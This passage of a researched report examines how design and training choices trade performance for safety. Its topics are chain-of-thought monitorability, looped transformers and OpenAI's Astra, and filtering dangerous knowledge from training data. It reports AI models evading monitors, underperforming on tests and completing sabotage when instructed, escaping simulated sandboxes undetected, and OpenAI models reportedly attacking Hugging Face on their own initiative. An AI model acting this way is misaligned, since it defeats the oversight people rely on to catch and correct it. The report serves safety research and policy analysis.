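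Models also don't always keep their reasoning separate from their answers. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* notes that Anthropic's models sometimes think in the answer itself, where graders are supposed to look. One contributor guessed that this had done more than the accidents to make these models less open in their reasoning than OpenAI's. Pachocki has described similar mixing at OpenAI, between a model's reasoning and messages that training does supervise. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it never grades the chain of thought, even though its graders read much of the model's thinking.

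Researchers have begun looking for remedies that sacrifice less performance than leaving the answers ungraded, which would be impractical for any company selling a chatbot. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, a post about the spillover research, reports two changes to the training method that made reasoning easier to monitor than ordinary training did. In two of the three settings, the models did their tasks as well as before or better, so developers may be able to undo some of this damage without losing performance.

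## Limiting reasoning that leaves no written trace

Leaving a model's chain of thought alone during training helps overseers only while the model needs to write one. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak (2025), then at OpenAI, said monitors could learn so much from this text because models had to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks and struggled to leave information out of it even when told to. Korbak also listed threats to this kind of monitoring, including latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in its internal numbers without turning them into text. How much latent reasoning a model can do depends partly on its architecture, which the developer chooses before training.

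### Why hard problems need written steps

Almost all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, each layer processes the numbers and passes them up, and the top layer's output determines the next token. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a model's depth as how far it can think in a single step, and notes that even the best models can't solve a complex problem in one pass. Instead, the model writes down an intermediate result, and that text enters at the bottom of the stack for another pass through all the layers.

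While it works on a later token, the model can also look up internal results from earlier ones. But each layer can use only what the layers below it produced, so a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as text. Suppose, as a simplification, that each layer can do one step of a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. A 60-layer model would need nine passes for a 500-step calculation, and would have to write down at least eight intermediate results that a monitor could read.

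### Recurrent depth and what it saves

Recurrent depth loosens this limit by sending a model's internal results through some or all of its layers again before it writes the next token. Models with this design are also called looped transformers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that anyone can download. It runs each token through its 22 layers twice, using the same weights (the numbers learned in training) both times, so it does 44 layers' worth of processing.

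Looping saves memory, because a conventional model with 44 different layers would need about twice as many weights in those layers. It doesn't reduce computation per token, since the looped model still does 44 layers of work, and it must store as many intermediate results for processing later tokens. In experiments that Raschka describes, looping left memorisation of facts nearly unchanged but improved scores on mathematics problems with several steps.

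Estimates of how much computing power looping saves overall differ widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, cites unnamed studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a September 2026 paper, *SMELT*, which compared looped and conventional models while keeping compute per token, total parameters and stored intermediate results about equal. It estimated that looping cut the training compute needed to reach the same quality by 6.8 to 18%. *SMELT* is the better guide because it controlled for those other factors.

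These figures also show what a developer would pay to do without looping:

extra compute = 1 ÷ (1 − share saved) − 1

*SMELT* estimates that an equally good conventional model needs about 7 to 22% more training compute. The figures in Kahn's article imply that it needs two to ten times as much. *SMELT*'s largest models had about 54 billion parameters, so the saving could differ for the biggest commercial models.

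Developers can also choose how many times to loop. Nanbeige's team found that a third pass improved the model a little but wasn't worth the extra computation, and that more passes made training slower and less stable. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times. Anyone running a 2025 research model could choose the number of loops after training, such as 8, 32 or 64. That model had two opening layers, four looped layers and two closing layers, so at 64 loops it processed each token through the equivalent of 260 layers. Its scores on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test, levelled off after about eight loops, but more loops helped with school mathematics and programming. The incentive to add loops is therefore strongest on problems that take many steps, where written working would be most useful to an overseer.

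### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how far a design has moved in this direction. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent calculations a model can perform without passing through something people can interpret. Deciding what people can interpret is difficult. Redwood Research has suggested a permissive rule that counts text as interpretable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material and the developer has not added new symbols or made the text encode some other kind of data.

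For a standard transformer, Redwood gives this approximation:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

Width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, context is how many tokens the model handles at once, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms arise because, under this measure, a calculation can combine only two values at a time. Adding 8,192 numbers in pairs, for example, takes 13 rounds. The depth of one pass is multiplied by the number of passes for a looped model, or by the number of steps taken without text for a model that reasons entirely in its internal numbers.

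In a hypothetical model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 to the depth.

| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 60 layers | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| The same 60 layers run twice | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| Standard model, 120 different layers | 120 × 86 | 10,320 |
| The same 60 layers run eight times | 8 × 5,160 | 41,280 |
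| Latent reasoning for 1,000 steps | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

By this measure, running 60 layers twice is no worse for oversight than building a conventional model with 120. Running them eight times goes well beyond current practice, since Redwood found no openly available model with a written chain of thought above 17,000. Even doubling the depth is significant, because openly available models have hardly become deeper in recent years. Redwood estimates that doubling it by looping equals years of ordinary growth.

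A developer can calculate a model's depth from its design before training starts, whereas monitorability tests need a model to run on. A company could set a maximum depth and know in advance whether a planned model would exceed it. But the measure ignores most of what happens in later training, including RL that makes the model's written reasoning hard to read. It can also mislead; Redwood attributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in its own definition of depth. Redwood recommends using depth alongside monitorability tests.

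### The joint statement of July 2025

Researchers at rival companies had publicly agreed that such choices mattered. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring written reasoning was imperfect but promising. The authors included staff of OpenAI, among them its chief scientist, Pachocki, and of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They warned that monitorability might be fragile and recommended that developers of leading models "consider the impact of development decisions" on it. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper also asked developers to report on this.

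The paper cited research on recurrent depth, but its recommendation was to consider how a decision would affect monitorability, which is much weaker than asking developers to avoid certain architectures. A company could follow it by weighing the loss of monitorability and then accepting it. The authors were individual researchers, and their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

### GPT-6 Astra

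On 1 September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, its forthcoming model. According to the article, the technique improved Astra's performance but meant that the model would reveal less of its thinking. This was not necessarily a serious problem in Astra, according to the report, but people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

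Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. The 2025 statement had not ruled the technique out, so any such red line was unwritten. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that after several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways that OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened.

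Pachocki replied on social media within hours that the depth of the computation graph (the full network of calculations behind each token) in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

If the factor of two is right, it rules out anything like the last two rows of the table above, unless GPT-4 was far deeper than outsiders suppose. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into an actual depth. Raschka thought it highly likely that Astra used looping, but he noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed the design and that the statement would also fit a model with no loops and twice as many ordinary layers.

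OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra was also much better at following instructions about what its reasoning should contain. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI treats a low figure as reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either.

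Reading the model's actions alongside its reasoning did not fully make up for this. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than Sol's. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests and sometimes complete sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests the risk is mostly in tasks that need little reasoning. The evidence of evasion came largely from tests where Astra had been told to evade, so it does not show how often the model would try this unprompted.

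OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Some of that difference could be due to the loss of monitorability, because a model that reveals less in its reasoning may be flagged less often for the same conduct. OpenAI added monitoring for misbehaviour to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, at what it called "significant compute cost". It gave no figure, but it did take on this expense for the sake of oversight.

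### Partial sacrifice or step backwards

OpenAI can argue that it gave something up. Published designs already ran their layers four times or more, so more depth was technically possible, and evidence from smaller models suggests that it would have helped with hard problems. There were also business reasons for more looping. Companies were complaining about the price of the best models, and Kahn notes that hidden reasoning makes a model harder for competitors to imitate through distillation. If OpenAI held back despite these incentives, concern for oversight explains that decision more convincingly than it explains hiding o1-preview's reasoning, which safety and commercial interest both favoured.

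But OpenAI has not shown that it could have built a better model without the limit. Nanbeige's team stopped at two passes because a third was not worth the computation, not for safety reasons. OpenAI may have run into the same problem at a larger scale, in which case its limit sacrificed little or no performance. Its public explanation came before Astra's release but in response to a critical news story, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to describe the design as restrained.

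Critics compare Astra with earlier models, and no leading model was publicly known to use recurrent depth before The Information's report. By that comparison, OpenAI accepted a technique that weakens oversight in return for better performance, and limiting its use of the technique doesn't count as a sacrifice. Gizmodo and Constantin both contrasted the decision with the paper Pachocki had co-written a year earlier. OpenAI did publish detailed monitorability results with the model, as that paper had recommended, but the public learned about the architecture from a leak.

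Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn worried more about the precedent Astra set than about the model itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, others might. OpenAI might also find it hard to stop. Once a company has learned to train looped models, adding another pass is a smaller step than adopting the technique was, and there is no published limit on depth.

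Both descriptions could be accurate, since one compares Astra with a deeper model that OpenAI might have built and the other compares it with its predecessors. The comparison with its predecessors has stronger evidence. OpenAI's researchers have acknowledged some use of looping, and the company's tests show that monitorability fell, whatever caused it. The only evidence that a better, deeper alternative existed is OpenAI's word. Of the four questions for a claimed sacrifice, two are satisfied, because OpenAI stated a reason and the restriction took effect. It is still unproven that a better option was available and that OpenAI knew what it was giving up. Test scores for a deeper version that OpenAI trained and rejected would settle both.

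OpenAI also promises in the system card not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The company doesn't specify the limit, so for now the promise doesn't require it to give anything up.

### What caused the decline

Nobody disputes that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The argument is over how much of the change comes from its architecture.

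In the essay that followed the release, Pachocki blamed three other developments: the mixing of reasoning with supervised messages and tool use, models' growing skill at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining, which has made models much smarter even when they write nothing down. Raschka also doubted that looping mattered much. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes less. He pointed out that OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and that this hasn't made people worry that Sol is much harder to interpret.

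Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, but argues that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published later, on 10 November 2026, with Pachocki among its authors, gives this view some support. It found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, as does lower perplexity, which means better prediction of text. This makes it hard to argue that architecture is irrelevant in general, though it doesn't show how much Astra's modest amount of looping contributed.

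The November study also found that RL and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. That March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had found that control was low in every leading model tested and fell with further training. Korbak, who investigated the reversal at OpenAI, wrote after Astra's release that the model's control had risen during RL, which had not happened with earlier models.

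Two abilities have therefore improved, possibly for different reasons. Looping gives a model extra passes through its layers, and so more room to work without text, which makes it a plausible cause of the improvement in unwritten reasoning. It is less clear why looping would make a model better at controlling what it writes. Even if Redwood is right about depth, something in the training probably explains part of the decline.

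In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, LessWrong contributor draganover (2026) presents evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at reasoning without text, and adds that architecture can increase this ability further. The correlation can't fully separate the causes, because newer models tend to differ from older ones in many ways. The cleanest test would be to train two large models that differ only in looping and compare their monitorability.

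What a developer would have to give up to reverse the decline depends on its cause. If looping is mostly responsible, the developer can go back to a conventional design, which *SMELT*'s figures imply might take roughly 7 to 22% more training compute. If better text prediction is responsible, the developer would have to hold back the model's general ability, for example by using a smaller model that writes more, and accept the monitorability tax that OpenAI tried to measure in 2025. In that case, limiting recurrent depth would be worth doing but would not be enough.

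### The UK institute's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the same properties in models from several developers. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's forecast was already pessimistic, as it had set out in May how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode.

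The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) gives the report's main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). To measure unwritten reasoning, the institute gave models mathematics problems to answer without showing any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about six. When the institute first tested Astra, in September, it warned that its estimate might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

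Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although this was still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

In another experiment, the institute asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of the total. The newest model tested, identified only by the code name DERWENT, escaped undetected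 in 32% of the runs in which it tried. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

These results weaken the case that Astra's architecture is the whole problem. Looping at OpenAI cannot explain why the monitor in the sandbox test did so badly, because Mythos 5.2 comes from a different developer and the monitor did not read any reasoning. The results also mean that a company that gives up written reasoning can't count on getting the same assurance from a model's actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

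### Promises and designs that favour inspection

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in interviews in November and December 2025 that Microsoft would give up some capability so that people could control AI in language they understand. This is one of the clearest promises of its kind. Microsoft does not appear to have released a model and reported how much performance it gave up, for example by publishing test scores for a stronger version that it decided not to use. Conventional reasoning models already do much of their work in text, so Microsoft can keep the promise with little sacrifice until a less readable design would give it a better product. If Microsoft later adopts or rejects a looped or latent-reasoning model, outsiders can compare that decision with what Suleyman said.

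Some researchers have designed models whose internal calculations people can follow directly, without relying on what the model writes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which almost all the weights were zero, so each part of the model connected to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a piece of text in computer code, they could isolate the small group of connections that performed the task and explain what each one contributed.

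Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models, which allow this level of inspection, needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. In Leike's terms, this is an alignment tax of 9,900 to 99,900%, and he feared that customers might not tolerate 10%. The models were also tiny, and the team had trouble making them larger without losing interpretability. No developer appears to have deployed one commercially. They are more likely to be used in research, and the team reported early success in using them to help explain how ordinary models work.

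## Removing dangerous knowledge and skills during training

Readable reasoning helps an overseer notice when a model does something dangerous. A developer can also try to build a model that can't do dangerous things, for instance by limiting what it learns about pathogens or by later training it to be worse at breaking into computers. Virologists and security engineers need much of the same knowledge for legitimate work, so they are usually the ones who get a less useful model.

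### Filter, train down or guard

A developer can filter dangerous content out of the training data before pretraining. Typically, a classifier scores each document for dangerous content, and the developer drops every document that scores above a chosen threshold. A model trained without this material has little dangerous knowledge for users to extract with cleverly worded requests, and publishing its weights doesn't change that. But the developer has to set the threshold before an expensive training run and can't easily correct a mistake afterwards. A strict filter also removes harmless documents on related subjects.

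A developer can instead let the model learn a skill and then reduce it with further training, which researchers call unlearning. This costs far less than a new pretraining run, and the developer can adjust it after testing the finished model. But Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that existing methods can have trouble eliminating harmful knowledge without damaging other abilities. Often they suppress the knowledge instead of erasing it, and it can come back.

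A developer can instead leave the skill in the model and restrict its use, by blocking risky requests or giving the model only to vetted customers. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 and the related Fable 5.1 as having the strongest cyber abilities (those useful for attacking or defending computers) of any model it had released, and relied on such controls. Legitimate experts can still use the full ability, and the developer can loosen the controls later. But the controls have to work on every request, and they are useless for a model that anyone can download, because users can run it without them.

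Filtering works best for knowledge contained in a small, recognisable set of documents, such as papers on making viruses more transmissible. It works poorly for hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one, and a model learns those skills from ordinary code.

### DALL·E 2 and the side effects of a filter

In 2022, OpenAI filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company preferred to lose many harmless images rather than let harmful ones through, because teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget.

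The filter also changed how the model depicted people. It had removed more pictures of women than of men, probably because women appeared more often in sexualised images and because the classifiers themselves were biased. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6% less frequent, so a model trained on the filtered data produced men more often than one trained on the original data. OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more influence in training. It trained another classifier to estimate the probability, p, that an image came from the unfiltered collection, and weighted each image accordingly:

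weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

An image with a p of 0.6, of a kind the filter had made rarer, would count one and a half times. With these weights, both changes in word frequency shrank to about 1%, so OpenAI had corrected most of the imbalance it measured without restoring the removed images. It found the problem by comparing models trained with and without the filter, and a developer who checked only for violent and sexual output would have missed it.

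### Two experiments with weapons knowledge

Filtering was harder for text models, because a page on how a disease spreads may be useful to a doctor as well as to a terrorist. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They compared six kinds of classifier on documents that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself was best at telling harmful documents from harmless ones but cost too much to run over a whole training set, so the team chose a much smaller model that did almost as well.

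They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents for each. To measure dangerous knowledge they used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% correctly and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the team compared how far each score was above that:

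share of knowledge kept = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

The reported 33% reduction therefore amounts to about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions. The unfiltered model was barely better than guessing, so there was little to remove. The team found no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology at the threshold it selected. Stricter thresholds mainly hurt chemistry and biology. In one variant, the large Claude model double-checked the small classifier's decisions, and the filtered model did slightly better on the harmful questions than the unfiltered one. This suggests that a classifier that does well on invented documents can still do badly on real ones.

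In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported larger effects and gave far more detail. The team came mostly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and AISI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. Software first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 papers. In the strictest version, the team removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main pretraining set.

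A milder version added a classifier to review the flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining. The classifier classed nearly half of them as acceptable, so the filter removed 4.96% of the documents at that stage, instead of the 9.36% that the list alone would have removed. Running the classifier took only 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model could get 46% of the WMDP biology questions right just by choosing the longest answer. They removed questions that other models could guess from the choices alone, and built a version in which the model rates each possible answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Anthropic's result, with both scores closer to 25%, may partly reflect how well its models handled multiple-choice tests.

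### Did general performance fall?

Neither team found a loss in general performance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no degradation in common sense, reading comprehension or 53 non-biology subjects. By the usual definition, filtering therefore had an alignment tax of about 1% in compute and close to zero in general performance.

However, a filter for dangerous biology will hardly affect scores on a law or history test. O'Brien and colleagues claimed only that there was no net degradation of abilities outside biology. They also kept the amount of training equal by repeating some data and adding other scientific documents. Replacements might be harder to find for a developer that has already used most of the good text available.

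*Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's study both used models much weaker than the best commercial ones. A more capable model might infer missing facts from the rest of its training data, which would make filtering less effective as models improve. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers some evidence against this worry. The study removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a substitute for a dangerous subject, and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a filtered model would need about 7,000 times as much compute to become as good at medicine as an unfiltered one. A model of that size is small by current standards, and no one has published a comparable test on a leading model.

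The choice of medicine also makes the lost performance easy to see, because the filter is meant to remove an ability that people need. By Leike's measure of extra compute, the tax would be nearly 700,000% for a doctor and roughly nothing for a programmer.

### What OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. In the accompanying model card, quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters from GPT-4o, which customers could use only through OpenAI.

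The model card does not show how much filtering reduced the model's performance. *Deep Ignorance*, an EleutherAI post accompanying the paper, notes that developers who report filtering have not published their methods, how much data they removed, or a precise measure of its effect on the model. Without an otherwise identical unfiltered model for comparison, outsiders can't tell whether gpt-oss knows less biology because of the filter or because it is smaller than OpenAI's best model. OpenAI may have made the comparison privately. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and co-wrote the paper, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly afford such work but were "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly because of competition and concern over copyright.

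There is even less evidence for Anthropic's own products. Chen and colleagues described an experiment but did not announce that Anthropic would use the filter in a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions filtering by "deduplication and classification" without specifying any dangerous material. By the four questions, the 2025 study measured how much performance Anthropic might sacrifice by filtering, but it was not itself a sacrifice.

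### Biology models without viruses

Developers of specialised biology models have given clearer accounts of what they left out. These models learn from protein or DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, released an open version of its protein model ESM3 in 2024. According to the paper *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, the company removed viral proteins from this version's training data, along with proteins related to the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also removed labels that would have let users ask for such proteins.

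The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, and its partners did something similar with Evo 2, a DNA model released in February 2025. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people and other animals, plants and fungi) from the training data, but kept phages, which infect bacteria.

Both exclusions worked in the developers' own tests. The open ESM3 was much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins than in other proteins. Evo 2's predictions for proteins from human viruses were close to random, but it predicted the effects of mutations in human and bacterial proteins well. The exclusion therefore made Evo 2 almost useless for the excluded material but only slightly less useful for most other biology.

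Evo 2's exclusion of these viruses also hinders some researchers who are working on protection against them. Predicting the effect of a mutation can help them judge whether a new variant will escape a vaccine, or which part of a virus a drug should attack. The exclusion also covers the harmless viruses that gene therapists use to carry DNA into human cells, and even viruses that infect only plants. Researchers can still use Evo 2 to study phages, which may be useful against antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and a team from Arc and Stanford later used Evo models to design phages that worked in the laboratory.

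Evo 2 does better on the four questions than most commercial cases. The viral sequences were publicly available and easy to include. The developers gave biosecurity as their reason for excluding them, tested what the model could no longer do, and released it in that state. They had no obvious commercial reason to make it worse at virology. EvolutionaryScale's position was less simple because it kept its largest model for its own service and stood to gain if the open one was less useful. That would explain why it released a small model, but not why it removed viruses in particular.

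The main objection is that once a model is open, other people can train the removed abilities back into it. O'Brien and colleagues answer that filtering makes this much harder, though not impossible. Their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the team trained the model on unrelated Wikipedia text, whereas the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A company adapting a circuit-broken model for its own business might therefore remove the protection by accident.

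Filtering can't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody supplies along with a question. This is a gap in the protection for an open model, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a closed model could make use of it. The company could give trusted researchers, such as virologists, access to a reference library that the model can consult. Those researchers would get back some of what the filter removed, without the company restoring it for other users.

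### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, about a week after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that only selected organisations could use. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that Opus 4.7's cyber abilities were less advanced than Mythos Preview's, and that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". This means trying to reduce cyber abilities while leaving others intact. The company did not describe the method or say how well it worked.

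The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* made a stronger claim than Anthropic did, under the heading "Anthropic deliberately throttles cyber capabilities". Anthropic described an experiment, which may fail. The test scores below should show whether it worked. The cyber scores come from the system card, as summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, and the coding scores come from The Decoder. All scores are percentages.

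| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (ordinary software engineering) | 53.4 | 64.3 | 77.8 |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 74 | 73 | 83 |
| Cybench (hacking-competition puzzles) | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Firefox 147 (full exploits of an old browser version) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 72 |

Opus 4.7 scores 10 points below Mythos Preview on CyberGym, but a gap of this kind would exist even if Anthropic had done nothing to Opus 4.7's cyber skills, because Mythos Preview is a better model in general. Mowshowitz attributes its lead partly to its greater size. Opus 4.7 is also 13.5 points behind on SWE-bench Pro, where Anthropic wanted the best score it could get. Mythos Preview failed 37% fewer tasks than Opus 4.7 on CyberGym and 38% fewer on SWE-bench Pro, so the two gaps are almost the same when measured by failures.

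The very large gap on Firefox 147 doesn't help show whether training reduced Opus 4.7's abilities either, because Opus 4.6 was just as far behind and Anthropic had not claimed to have reduced its abilities. UK AISI also found a large difference before Opus 4.7 existed, when it tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview was the first to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts, and Opus 4.6 was the next best.

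The best evidence in the public figures that the experiment had some effect comes from comparing Opus 4.7 with its predecessor, Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.7 closed about 45% of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If it had made the same progress on CyberGym, it would have scored about 78%. It scored 73%, so the experiment might have lowered its score by around five points.

It is still weak evidence, because scores can fall from one model to the next without anyone intending it. On BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for hard-to-find facts, Opus 4.7 scored 79.3%, down from 83.7% for Opus 4.6. That drop is bigger than the one on CyberGym, though Anthropic had not tried to make the model worse at searching. The Cybench results don't resolve this, since all three models scored near the maximum.

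The Firefox test is evidence of the opposite. Opus 4.7 seldom produced a full exploit, but it made partial progress much more often than Opus 4.6, which did so in 22.8% of trials. Mowshowitz puts Opus 4.7's rate at 45.2%, while a later Anthropic system card gives 35.2% for partial or full success. By either figure, the model got better at an important part of the task during training that Anthropic was using to try to reduce its cyber abilities.

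In its system card, Anthropic rated Opus 4.7's cyber abilities "roughly similar" to those of Opus 4.6. If the company did limit these abilities during training, that mostly cancelled out an improvement, and customers who switched from Opus 4.6 lost very little. Blocking requests had a far larger effect, cutting the CyberGym score from 73.1% to 7.1%.

Some users suspected a different motive for weaker models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* describes weeks of complaints that Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, and speculation that Anthropic was saving money or moving compute to Mythos. Anthropic denied making changes to redirect compute. Saving compute would not explain why Opus 4.7 improved so much at ordinary programming while its CyberGym score did not improve. Wanting to keep Mythos Preview distinct as a product could explain that pattern,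 but Opus 4.7 was already so far behind on exploits that weakening it further would have made little difference to buyers.

Anthropic gave its safety reason at the time, so the case meets one of the four tests for a sacrifice. It is unclear whether the reduction took effect in the released model, and whether Anthropic knew how much performance it was giving up. The company could answer both questions by publishing scores for the same model trained without the experiment, as DeepSeek did on a small scale for its language reward.

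If training did remove some ability, giving legitimate users more access won't bring it back. Anthropic invited security professionals to apply to a Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some of the blocks on requests, but this only helps with skills the model still has. A company that both reduces a skill and blocks requests for it therefore leaves its most trusted customers with a weaker tool than if it had only blocked requests.

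### Leaving a skill untrained

Anthropic described a milder approach for its next Opus models. In its July 2026 announcement of Opus 5, quoted by Willison, the company wrote that it had "intentionally avoided" training both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. With this approach, the developer declines to teach a skill instead of training it down, and accepts whatever the model picks up from the rest of its training.

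The models picked up a great deal. Opus 4.8 scored 78.8% on CyberGym, which is almost exactly where Opus 4.7 would have been if its cyber skills had kept pace with its coding. Opus 5 improved much more. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 compares it with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with the safeguards switched off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: share of targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
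| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In OSS-Fuzz, a model must find flaws in open-source software without hints and then exploit them. Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into working attacks. It was not behind in the same way on ordinary work, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* calls it the new state of the art on tests of coding and knowledge work. One would expect a gap mainly in exploitation if a developer had withheld training in that skill, and this gap is better evidence of deliberate restraint than anything in Opus 4.7's scores. It is still not proof, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may have differed in other ways.

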